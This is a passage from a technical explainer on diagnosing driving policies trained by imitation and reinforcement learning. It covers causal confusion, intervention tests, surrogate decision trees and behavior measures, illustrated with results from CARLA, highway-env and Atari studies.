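The imitator with more information predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The result fits that explanation, but the collision counts varied widely, and the comparison doesn't show which cue the network relied on.

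Their remedy trains one network to act with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random selection during training. They then run the network with different subsets in the real task and estimate how much each input helps or harms the score. In the two control tasks, this identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Asking an expert for the right action in selected situations also helped in those tasks, but not in the Atari games. They tested the remedy only on these simpler tasks, not on driving.

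Researchers soon found specific forms of the problem in driving. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the inertia problem in CARLA. In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped at the next moment, so the imitator associates low speed with not accelerating. It stops too often and has trouble starting again. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) mentions driving agents that stop at every pedestrian crossing, even when no pedestrian is there, because pedestrians and crossings often appear together in recordings.

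Newer planners that go directly from camera images to a path have a similar weakness. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a planner can get competitive scores from the car's own motion and the navigation command alone. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) addresses this with a separate scene branch that makes one planning decision without using the car's own motion. In tests on recorded driving, its network relied less on that shortcut. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the gap between good scores on recordings and poor closed-loop driving to causal confusion. Its training method reached a 48.64% success rate on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, well ahead of earlier systems, but a better score alone doesn't show that causal confusion was holding those systems back.

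Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the problem to feedback rather than causal confusion: the imitator's own mistakes take it into situations that the expert never demonstrated. Letting the imitator drive and asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches is a general remedy that works under either explanation, but it takes considerable resources. The same paper says that nobody has shown that a fix for one form of the problem works for another, and calls the whole family of problems a standing hazard of imitation learning.

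### Wrong cues in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives some protection against reliance on misleading cues, because the policy is trained on the results of its own actions. A policy that waited for its own brake light before braking would crash during training and lose reward. But training corrects reliance on a cue only when the policy's actions can separate that cue from the real cause. If traffic is heavier by day than at night, for example, the policy could still learn to respond to daylight instead of traffic, because its steering and braking don't affect how the two are correlated.

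Ding and colleagues tested this with SAC agents in four driving tasks in CARLA. In each task, two parts of the observation were correlated during training, and the correlation changed in the test. The table gives the test rewards, scaled so that 1.00 is the reward ordinary SAC earned under the training conditions.

| Task | Ordinary SAC | SAC with random noise added to its inputs in training | Ding and colleagues' method |
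|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.04 |

Ding and colleagues replace one input in a recorded moment with its value from another moment, chosen to differ as much as possible in that input and as little as possible in the others. A learned model then predicts what would have happened next, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data. This breaks the links between inputs, whereas small random noise leaves them mostly intact. They warn that the method can also break genuine links.

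The high rewards in the last column show that the test conditions weren't too difficult. But only Brightness and CarType include an input irrelevant to the task. In Behavior and Crossing, both parts of the observation matter, so ordinary SAC may have failed there because the combination was new, not because it relied on a wrong cue. All the tasks also used short lists of numbers as observations, not images.

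In a small experiment in *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) show that a policy can look sensible while relying on the wrong input. They trained a DQN agent on a grid with a traffic light and one car ahead, and deliberately scrambled the light's color during training. The agent learned to move when the car ahead moved. As long as that car obeys the light, this works perfectly, and the agent's actions would correlate with a color it can't use. When they made the car ahead drive through a red light, the agent followed it.

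Gajcin and Dusparic detected the fault by comparing the agent with others trained on different subsets of the inputs. An agent that ignored the other car's action stopped correctly at the red light, so the altered situation was solvable. But the agent needs that input in other situations to avoid running into the car ahead. A single correlation for a whole drive can therefore average over situations where an input is essential and situations where it is misleading. Because Gajcin and Dusparic planted the fault, their result shows that the method can find such a fault but doesn't show how often one arises naturally.

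An agent trained by offline reinforcement learning can also rely on a wrong cue, because it learns from a fixed recording and can't try out actions that would expose the mistake. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* tested whether choosing the training samples more selectively would help. Selective sampling raised the reward in test environments with randomly placed goals but made little difference when the goal was fixed. Reward functions learned from people's preferences can also depend on the wrong features. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which this happened even with many human comparisons.

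### Agreement with human intuition

Researchers often judge an analysis by whether it matches what a good driver would do. This comparison can catch real faults, like the Aptiv team's scaling error. It would also give reason to question a policy whose throttle followed the brightness of the sky.

But a wrong account can also seem right. Before the car ahead ran the red light, a plot of the behavior of Gajcin and Dusparic's agent would have shown it stopping at red and going at green. A driver would find that plausible, and would also accept the claim that cruise control opens the throttle because it detects a hill.

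Intuition can also reject a sound policy. Someone who expects the throttle to correlate with speed would suspect a fault in a cruise control that works almost perfectly. The policy that accelerated at empty blind corners looks reckless to a person who can't see around them, but in the simulator it had exact information that nobody was there. It would be dangerous in a real car without that information, so the person's objection is a good reason not to deploy it, but weak evidence of how the policy uses its inputs.

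Researchers rely on intuition even to decide which cues are misleading. Ding and colleagues designed their tasks around correlations that are spurious by human common sense, and they treat brightness as irrelevant to driving. That is reasonable for a policy that receives exact positions, but slowing down in the dark could be sensible for one that uses cameras.

Intuition is least useful when people apply it after seeing the result. Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured how evenly their agent spread its attention over five categories of scene elements, using entropy, which is highest when all five get equal shares. In danger, the average entropy rose slightly, from 1.770 to 1.803 bits out of a possible 2.32, although they note that one might expect attention to narrow. They attribute the rise to a shift of attention from the road, the largest category, to other road users. This is arithmetically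 plausible, but a fall would have been just as easy to explain, by saying that the agent was focusing on the threat. If either change would have been taken to confirm that the agent handles danger sensibly, the rise isn't evidence that it does.

Analysts can make intuition more useful by writing down a specific prediction, and the result that would contradict it, before they look at the data. "The agent stops at red even if the car ahead doesn't" is a good example, because it would be false for a policy that follows the car ahead. Analysts can also test their own judgment by mixing in plots from a policy with a planted fault, such as following the car ahead, and checking whether reviewers notice it.

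## What happens when an input is changed on purpose?

Testing the prediction "the agent stops at red even if the car ahead doesn't" requires a scene with a red light and a moving car ahead, which the recorded traffic may not contain. An analyst can create this scene by editing the observation. Changing one input on purpose while holding everything else fixed is called an intervention.

Take the car-following policy, acceleration = 0.2 × gap error + 0.5 × relative speed, at one recorded moment. The analyst switches the lead vehicle's brake light from off to on, runs the policy again and compares the two outputs:

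effect = action after the change − action before the change

Changing the light has no effect on the acceleration, even though the two had a correlation of −0.57. Reducing the gap error by 5 m lowers the acceleration by 1 m/s². Correlations between the inputs can't distort these results, because every other input has the same value in the runs with and without the change.

If the policy samples its actions, the analyst should compare action probabilities, or use the same random numbers before and after changing the input. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), which changes the written instructions given to a driving model, warns that random sampling can alter the manoeuvre even when the instruction stays the same.

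### One step, a whole drive or a new policy

Three kinds of test go by similar names, such as "removing an input", but answer different questions:

| Test | What the analyst does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | Edits one observation and runs the policy once more | Does this input affect the action here? |
| Closed-loop | Makes the change and lets the drive continue | Does it affect the driving that follows? |
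| Retraining | Trains a new policy without the input | How well can a policy drive without this information? |

One-step and closed-loop tests can give different results for the same policy. Suppose a faulty sensor reports every gap as 5 m longer than it is. In a one-step test, the car-following policy accelerates by an extra 1 m/s². In a closed-loop test where the fault persists and the lead vehicle holds its speed, the ego vehicle closes in until the reported gap matches the target gap. It then keeps following 5 m too close, with no extra acceleration.

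### Hidden road users

The July 2026 *Pictura* study by Yin and colleagues is the clearest example of these tests on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. It compares Alberti, a policy that receives images from four simulated cameras, with a position-based policy. Both learned by self-play with PPO for 50 billion steps.

In 88,000 cases, the researchers removed a nearby road user and measured the change in the critic's value estimate and in the braking probability, the total probability of all actions that slow the car. They grouped the results by how much of the road user was hidden from view.

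Alberti's responses shrank as more of the road user was hidden. It didn't respond to completely hidden road users. This follows from the set-up, since deleting them doesn't change the images, and mainly confirms that Alberti gets no other information about them. The position-based policy could have learned to ignore hidden road users, but the test shows that it didn't.

These averages use absolute changes, so they don't show whether a road user made the policy brake more or less. The 88,000 removals also come from only 16 scenes, so they are far from independent.

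A second test does show the direction. The researchers froze a scene and moved an artificial pedestrian along a path that passed behind a vehicle. Alberti's value estimate and braking probability began to change as the pedestrian came into view. The braking response peaked at about 20 m, where the pedestrian was fully visible, and both responses returned towards zero once the pedestrian was hidden again. The position-based policy's value estimate stayed affected throughout, and its braking probability varied considerably along the path.

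Both tests cover single steps. To study whole manoeuvres, Yin and colleagues chose recorded moments when the ego vehicle was approaching a blind corner with an oncoming vehicle hidden behind it. Each policy took over from the same moment while all other road users followed their recorded paths. Over hundreds of these paired runs, Alberti approached more slowly than the position-based policy and was further from the hidden vehicle when it came into view. From then on, both policies slowed at similar rates, so Alberti's extra margin came from its slower approach. In one example, with cross traffic behind a building, Alberti stopped before the corner and then edged forward, while the position-based policy accelerated through the junction ahead of the hidden car.

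The takeovers change the policy rather than an input. To find out the hidden vehicle's effect, the researchers compared these corners with similar but empty corners where the position-based policy accelerated. The empty corners may differ in other ways, but repeating the drives from the same starting moments with the hidden vehicle deleted would isolate its effect. The other road users also couldn't react to the ego vehicle, which matters most when it pulls out in front of them.

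### What retraining measures

Yin and colleagues trained a second position-based policy without three kinds of input that a camera can't measure directly: the speeds of other road users, the ego vehicle's distance from the lane centre, and its angle to the lane. They used the same network and replaced the missing inputs with zeros. The table compares the two policies at medium density on the CARLA training maps and in full traffic on street layouts from the Waymo dataset, which weren't used to train either policy.

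| | With the inputs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA: drives with an at-fault collision | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| CARLA: goals reached per vehicle | 15.4 | 12.8 |
| Waymo layouts: drives with an at-fault collision | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Waymo layouts: drives that left the road | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Waymo layouts: vehicles that reached their goal | 72% | 59% |

On the CARLA maps, the policy without these inputs collided slightly less often. The original policy may still use the speeds of other cars, since the new policy had 50 billion steps to learn a different way of driving, perhaps by keeping larger margins, which would fit the lower number of goals. The difference in collisions could also be ordinary variation between training runs. The comparison measures how much the three kinds of information help together, which depends on where the policies drive. To find out whether the original policy uses other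 cars' speeds, an analyst would have to change those speeds in its observation.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes a serious argument for retraining. When a network does worse after losing an input, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliarity of the edited input. Training the network on edited inputs makes them familiar, so only the missing information can lower its accuracy. The method, called remove and retrain, compares this loss in accuracy with the loss after removing inputs at random. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible tests of attributions, although each measurement requires a full training run.

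But the 2018 paper itself notes that the retrained network isn't the one being studied, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that findings about the new network might not hold for the original. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that retraining measures which inputs matter to overall accuracy, not to a particular prediction, and that other inputs may make up for the ones removed. For example, if two readings of relative speed are nearly identical, retraining without one of them would barely reduce accuracy, even if the original policy relied entirely on that one.

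### From saliency maps to predictions

Researchers had already used interventions to check explanations of game-playing agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 46 claims about agents rested on saliency maps. Only three of those claims had more direct experimental evidence.

The researchers recommend stating each claim so that an experiment can contradict it. The claim should say that certain objects are salient, that the agent has therefore learned to recognize something specific, and that this results in a specific behavior. They tested three such claims on agents trained with an actor-critic method to play the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. Their software let them change the state of the game and redraw the screen, so the edited images were still valid game screens.

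In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on one side of the screen and stronger on the other. It should have moved with the bricks if the agent recognized tunnels in general.

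In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then earned less reward, and how much less depended on the change, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. So the score affected how the agent played, but its saliency gave little indication of how much.

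The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. Over 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency, which looked like overwhelming evidence under an ordinary significance test. When the researchers moved the enemies, that correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the five enemies' correlations exceeded 0.07 in magnitude.

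In the tunnel and enemy tests, Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency map after the change, not the agent's actions. The results therefore discredit the maps as evidence, but the agent may still aim at tunnels or avoid enemies. A test of a driving policy should also measure the policy's actions.

The same approach would work for the lidar-based agent that Cai and colleagues trained. They took its saliency maps as a sign that it attends to its surroundings reasonably, but that claim is hard to disprove. A testable claim would be that the agent chooses a low target speed because of an oncoming car. The analyst could delete that car from the simulated scan and check whether the target speed rises.

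### Tests on driving agents

Later researchers have run similar tests on planners, though mostly on ones trained by imitation. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner in CARLA to copy a rule-based driver. The planner receives a list of objects with their positions, so scenes are easy to edit.

When the researchers moved a construction site from the ego vehicle's lane to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign in the road, the planner didn't react to the sign. They also rotated the ego vehicle on the spot in four scenarios where oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. In all four, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed at a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees.

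Gerstenecker and colleagues explain that the rule-based driver pulls out only when the road is clear, so the planner learned to treat its own rotation as a sign of a clear road. Correlations from successful drives would not reveal this, because rotation and speed would also rise together in a planner that checks for traffic. But these examples were chosen to expose failures, so they don't show how often the planner makes such mistakes.

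Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the same planner to compare attention with object removal in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. Listing the objects in a different order changes this planner's output, so they first measured how large those changes were. They then counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or moved the path by more than 1.5 m on average. Only 1% of reorderings had effects that large.

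On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, attention identified that object 98.3% of the time. On straight multi-lane roads with two relevant objects, it identified only 48.6% of them. It also produced many false alarms. Even with a strict threshold, when attention selected only one object on a straight single-lane road, that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time. Some of the objects behind these false alarms may have had small effects, since an object that slows the planner by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant here.

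### Impossible scenes and side effects

An edited scene may be impossible or unlike anything in training, and the same objection applies to independent replacement in Shapley values. An edit can also alter more than the analyst intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. In highway-env, for example, deleting a car's whole row from the input avoids leaving a half-deleted vehicle, but the cars below it move up and every later input changes.

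The best way to change an input is to change the simulated scene and let the simulator produce the new observation. With real camera images, the analyst has to edit the pixels and check the result. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compares three programs for removing objects from driving images. Five people rated the results, and the best program scored 4.61 out of 5. It also removed shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal the missing object.

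Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, removed pedestrians from real images and gave the original and edited versions to six published driving policies, most of which had learned at least partly from demonstrations. To check the edits, they used a separate detection program, which found the pedestrian in all the original images and in 8.5% of the edited ones. They also pasted the same kind of filled-in patch onto empty road. The patch had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian, so most of that effect came from the pedestrian's absence rather than from traces of the editing.

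Their main result covers 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of the pedestrian's path. When the pedestrian was shown, the plan moved by at least 0.5 m and gained at least 0.5 m of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Most of the recorded cars were stationary, so in many cases the researchers had set the policy's speed input to 4 or 8 m/s, which may have created an unfamiliar combination of inputs. But the rate was the same at the recorded speeds, where the policy avoided the pedestrian in one of 53 cases.

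An unfamiliar scene can also be worth testing because it could happen in real driving. The training data for PlanT 2.0 contained no scene like the one in the rotation test, but a car that has started to pull out may well meet oncoming traffic, so the test exposes a real danger.

### Interactions and other roads

Changing one part of an input at a time can miss effects that depend on two parts together. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. If only one is removed, the other still blocks the turn, so a removal test would class both as irrelevant. They instead start with an empty road and add one vehicle at a time.

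But adding vehicles one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a policy overtakes a slow car unless another car is alongside, in which case it brakes. The table gives the braking, in m/s², in made-up versions of both situations.

| Cars present | Left turn: two approaching cars | Highway: A is slow and ahead, B is alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 4 | 0 |
| Only B | 4 | 0 |
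| Both | 4 | 2 |

On the highway, adding either car alone to an empty road has no effect, but removing either one from the full scene ends the braking. Running all four combinations of the two cars reveals both patterns. Testing every combination of eight vehicles would take 256 runs per scene, but the eight vehicles form only 28 pairs, so testing pairs is usually practical.

The results also hold only for the kinds of scene tested. Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on 88 images from Boston, then tested them on 148 images from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four of the predictions held. The policies ranked in roughly the same order for how far they planned to drive and how steady their plans were, but only 60% of the individual values stayed within the range estimated from Boston. Fourteen images were enough to establish that darkening the image moved every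 policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. Establishing whether a policy responded to danger at all would take between 57 and 1,326 images for most of them.

All these plans were single steps from recordings, so they don't show whether a policy would have braked a moment later.

### Testing one correlation

Suppose an analyst finds that a car-following policy's acceleration has a correlation of about −0.6 with the lead vehicle's brake light. This fits both the original policy, which ignores the light, and the copy that learned to use the light instead of the relative speed:

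copy's acceleration = 0.2 × gap error − 1.6 × light + 0.8

The light is 1 when on and 0 when off. For simplicity, the relative speed is always −2 or 2 m/s. In 90% of moments, either the light is on and the relative speed is −2 m/s, or the light is off and the relative speed is 2 m/s.

The analyst first writes down the claim and what would contradict it: "Switching the light on, with all else fixed, lowers the acceleration by at least 0.3 m/s² on average. If the effect is smaller, the policy doesn't rely on the light to any important degree." The threshold should reflect what matters for driving, not statistical significance.

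The analyst next chooses which moments to edit, taking one from each of 100 separate drives to avoid counting near-copies as independent evidence. The analyst also checks that the edited combinations occur in the recording. They do here, because the light doesn't match the relative speed in 10% of moments. If these combinations never occurred, the result would depend on how the policy handles unfamiliar inputs.

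Before changing the light, the analyst runs the policy twice on the same observations to measure any randomness. The analyst also makes a control change that shouldn't matter, such as moving a distant car behind the ego vehicle by a metre. *D'BEAST* (2026) uses a similar control for explanations based on an agent's past experiences. It removes the same number of randomly chosen, unrelated experiences, which should leave the decision unchanged.

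The analyst then changes the light, the relative speed, both together and the gap error. Starting from moments when the light is off and the relative speed is 2 m/s, the two policies would give these effects on acceleration, in m/s²:

| Change | Original policy | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0 | −1.6 |
| Relative speed to −2 m/s | −2 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | −1.6 |
| Gap error reduced by 5 m | −1 | −1 |

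The correlations with the light were almost the same, but the first two rows separate the policies completely. A neural network's effects would vary from moment to moment, so the analyst should plot each effect as well as calculate the average. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1 m/s² across the 100 drives, the average is accurate to about ±0.2 m/s². Repeating the test at short and long gaps would show whether the effect of the light depends on distance.

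The last step is a closed-loop test. The analyst restarts the simulator from a saved moment with the correct gap and equal speeds, keeps the lead vehicle at a constant speed and disables its brake light. The original policy holds its position. The copy accelerates at 0.8 m/s², and because it doesn't use the relative speed, nothing damps its motion. Its gap oscillates between the correct length and 8 m too short, with a period of about 14 seconds. If the correct gap is less than 8 m, the copy hits the lead vehicle.

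If the policy turns out to be the copy, the analyst can report that switching on the light lowers its acceleration by 1.6 m/s² in this traffic, and that a failed light makes it follow dangerously close. To make a claim about other traffic, such as traffic where drivers often tap their brakes, the analyst would need to repeat the test on new drives.

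## How can a whole policy or a recurring habit be explained?

An intervention can show that a lit brake light lowers a policy's acceleration by 1.6 m/s² in one kind of traffic. A passenger or a safety engineer usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the car tailgates or how it behaves at junctions. Knowing which inputs matter doesn't answer these questions, because the distance to the vehicle ahead could contribute the most to every braking decision whether the car usually stays 10 m or 40 m behind.

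Explaining one action at a time doesn't explain a habit, because each action can be reasonable even when the pattern isn't. *BXRL* gives the example of a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of requests. The song may suit each of those requests, so only its frequency needs explaining. Similarly, a car might change lanes every ten seconds, each time for a slightly faster lane. Across the methods covered by three surveys, *BXRL* counts 105 papers that explain single actions and 192 that explain whole policies, but no method that explains a recurring pattern chosen by the user.

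### Imitating the policy with a simpler model

An analyst can describe a whole policy by fitting a surrogate model, a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. The analyst runs the policy, records each observation with the resulting action, and fits the surrogate to these pairs.

The most common choice is a decision tree. The fitting program tries every input and threshold and keeps the split that makes the actions on each side as similar as possible. It then splits each side in the same way until the tree reaches a size limit. The tree's action for each final group, called a leaf, is the group's most common manoeuvre or its average acceleration.

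For the known car-following policy, acceleration = 0.2 × gap error + 0.5 × relative speed, a tree with four leaves would split both inputs at zero. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with the standard deviations used so far, the leaves give these accelerations:

| | Relative speed 0 or below | Relative speed above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap error 0 or below | −1.6 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
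| Gap error above 0 | 0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |

This tree explains 64% of the variation in acceleration, and a tree with 16 leaves would explain 88%, but a linear regression recovers the exact rule with two coefficients. A tree is better for the policy that brakes in proportion to its distance from the lane centre, because a few splits can separate large offsets on either side from small ones.

Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the policy. For manoeuvres, it is the share of recorded observations for which both choose the same action. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules to policies with continuous actions, uses the mean squared difference between the two actions. *DreamTest* (2026) reports the share of variation the surrogate explains, which was 82% for a parking agent and 64% for a camera-based agent driving a simulated model car. The lower figure suggests that camera-based policies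 are harder to imitate, although the surrogate in this case was a neural network built to find likely failures, which a person can't read.

A fidelity figure needs a baseline for comparison. The highway agent that Lazzaroni analyzed chose "faster" 60% of the time, so a tree that always predicts "faster" would have a fidelity of 60%. Reporting fidelity separately for each manoeuvre would reveal that this tree never predicts a lane change.

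### Why a close match can still drive badly

Fidelity counts every recorded step equally, but the result of a drive can depend on a few of them. Suppose a surrogate chooses the same action as the policy 98% of the time and its errors are independent. In a highway episode of 40 decisions, the chance of at least one different action is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. As in imitation learning, that action may lead the surrogate into situations that the recordings don't cover.

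The four-leaf tree has a problem of this kind. Suppose it follows a vehicle at the same speed, with a gap 10 m too long. The original policy would accelerate at 2 m/s² and correct the gap. The tree's acceleration is 0, so it stays 10 m too far back for as long as the lead vehicle holds its speed. In the recordings, the two speeds may be equal only briefly, but the tree can remain in that state for a whole drive.

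In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) measured how far fidelity and performance can diverge. They used the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and LunarLander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. None of these tasks involved driving. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C (another actor-critic method) and recorded 1,000 episodes per environment. They then fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression as surrogates. The logistic regression turns weighted sums of the inputs into a probability for each action. Each surrogate then acted on its own, and the table gives its total reward as a percentage of the original agent's.

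| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

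The table leaves out the A2C agents in the two Atari games because they repeated a single action, which any surrogate can copy perfectly. Linear regression did so badly partly because it predicts an action's number. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine.

For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earned less than a quarter as much reward. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the policy. But if the surrogate is meant to explain the policy, a score of 198.4% is also a warning, because a surrogate that earns twice as much reward as the agent must behave differently in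 ways that matter. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a similar mismatch, with one surrogate performing poorly at 82.9% fidelity and another outperforming its agent at 54.7%.

A surrogate can also match a policy's score but behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree kept a pole balanced on a cart in all 50 test episodes, as the original network could. However, the tree switched the force rapidly back and forth, while the network pushed the cart smoothly. Passengers in a car would notice this difference at once, so an analyst should compare how the surrogate and the policy drive as well as their scores.

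The remedy from imitation learning also works here, with the original policy as the expert that labels the situations the surrogate reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama used this approach in an early method for extracting decision trees, published in 2018. Saulières lists 34 works on surrogates for policies, half of which use decision trees.

### How much of a tree can a person read?

A decision tree that performs well may be too large to understand. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed trees up to 1,024 leaves and then removed branches step by step. On two simulated walking and running tasks, even the unpruned trees earned only 46% and 56% of the original agents' reward. In LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 89.8% of the original agent's reward, one with 126 leaves earned 62.1%, and one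 with 32 leaves earned 78.4%. Rewards varied so much between episodes that the 32-leaf tree's advantage over the 126-leaf tree may be due to chance. They also note that leaf count may be a poor measure of readability, because a larger tree with familiar inputs can be easier to follow.

The trees in *ReShap* illustrate both problems. The paper prints only the first three levels to keep them legible but measures reward with the full trees, so readers see a different model from the one tested. In the Atari games, the inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, so a rule such as "feature 13 is above 0.81" is hard for a person to interpret. The LunarLander trees are clearer because they use physical quantities, such as vertical speed, which the PPO agent's tree splits on first.

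In highway-env, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses trees more narrowly, to explain a safety filter that blocks actions to enforce a distance of 20 m. The trees can show a user why a lane change was unavailable, but not why the agent would have changed lanes.

### Turning a habit into a number

A surrogate has to cover everything the policy does, even if the analyst cares about only one habit. *BXRL*, from March 2026, instead defines a behavior measure, which is any function m that assigns a number to a policy. A higher number means that the policy shows the behavior more strongly. For tailgating, the paper suggests

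m(π) = average of [1 − π(slower | o)]

where π(slower | o) is the probability that the policy slows down when it receives observation o. The average covers a fixed set of observations in which the ego vehicle is close behind another. If there are three such observations and the policy slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the measure is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4.

Correlations can change with the traffic even if the policy stays the same. Fixing the observations avoids this problem because every policy faces the same situations, and the analyst doesn't need to run any new drives. But the result depends on the definition of tailgating. This formula counts a lane change as tailgating, because a policy that pulls out to overtake isn't choosing "slower". Subtracting the probabilities of the lane changes as well would correct this.

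The paper's main example comes from HighJax, a faster version of highway-env's highway task. An agent trained with PPO first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. Its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37 in the first million steps and to 0.85 by four million. The agent then drove faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

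To measure this tendency, the researchers picked six observations from moments when the agent chose "left", "right" or "faster" and crashed two steps later. There are two observations for each action. In one of the "faster" scenes, the ego vehicle is catching up with a slower car directly ahead. The collision measure averages the probability of the harmful action:

m = ⅓ × [average π(left) + average π(right) + average π(faster)]

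Each average covers only the two scenes for that action. Suppose a policy's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3 for "left", 0.2 and 0.4 for "right", and 0.9 and 0.7 for "faster". The averages are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, so m is 0.5.

The researchers tracked this measure throughout the training run. They chose the scenes because the agent had made these mistakes at six points in the same run, so the measure will tend to be high around those points. A low value would mean only that the agent avoids these six mistakes, since it could still crash in other ways. Users can define their own measures with the software that comes with HighJax. They pause a recorded drive and mark which actions count for or against a behavior, and the training program then scores every later policy on that measure.

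A behavior measure describes a habit but doesn't explain it. For explanations, *BXRL* proposes adaptations of three existing methods, but it implements none of them:

- Tracing the habit to training data. The analyst would calculate which changes to the network's weights increase m, then look for training records that pushed the weights in that direction. This would show a record's effect on one update, but not on the driving that followed from it.
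- Dividing m among the inputs with Shapley values. The result might be that seeing the distance to the vehicle ahead raises the tailgating measure and seeing the relative speed lowers it.
- Searching for the smallest change to the policy that would lower m to a chosen level. For the collision measure, the search might replace "faster" with "slower" close behind other cars and leave other situations almost unchanged.

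*D'BEAST* applies a method related to the first idea to a driving agent, although it explains single decisions. It compares the agent with versions that lack its logged bad experiences or the penalties for them. When one of these versions fails on a drive that the agent completes, the method looks for the smallest group of experiences whose removal would change the agent's choice. The explanation then lists those experiences, such as a road departure in training episode 435.

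Choosing observations that capture a habit fairly can be hard. If a measure of overtaking uses a scene with a slower car 20 m ahead, a policy that always pulls out at 10 m will get a low score. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, and no single observation contains them all. Some observations may never occur under a given policy, and its response to those could be arbitrary.

### Reviewing one situation many times

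Watching recordings takes more work than calculating a number, but it can reveal habits that nobody thought to define. In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues reported doing this with policies they had trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies often broke stop-sign rules when tested in CARLA, so the researchers watched 117 of these violations.

| What happened | Share of violations |
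|---|---|
| There was no other vehicle, or none that the policy had to interact with | 62% |
| The policy stopped to yield, but before or after the stop sign | 24% |
| The policy didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

The policy seems to have learned to stop for vehicles rather than for signs, probably because of how it was rewarded. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common there, so Sisask and colleagues set no penalty for crossing either. Collisions reduced the reward, so stopping was worthwhile only if another vehicle was coming.

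A closed-loop test on the Tartu map supported this account. In 63 scenes, one vehicle approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which vehicle yielded in only one scene. No vehicles collided in the original runs, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of them. This works when every vehicle runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first.

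The percentages show that a single violation count combines harmless, untidy and dangerous driving. They don't measure how often the policy handles a stop sign correctly, because all 117 cases are violations.

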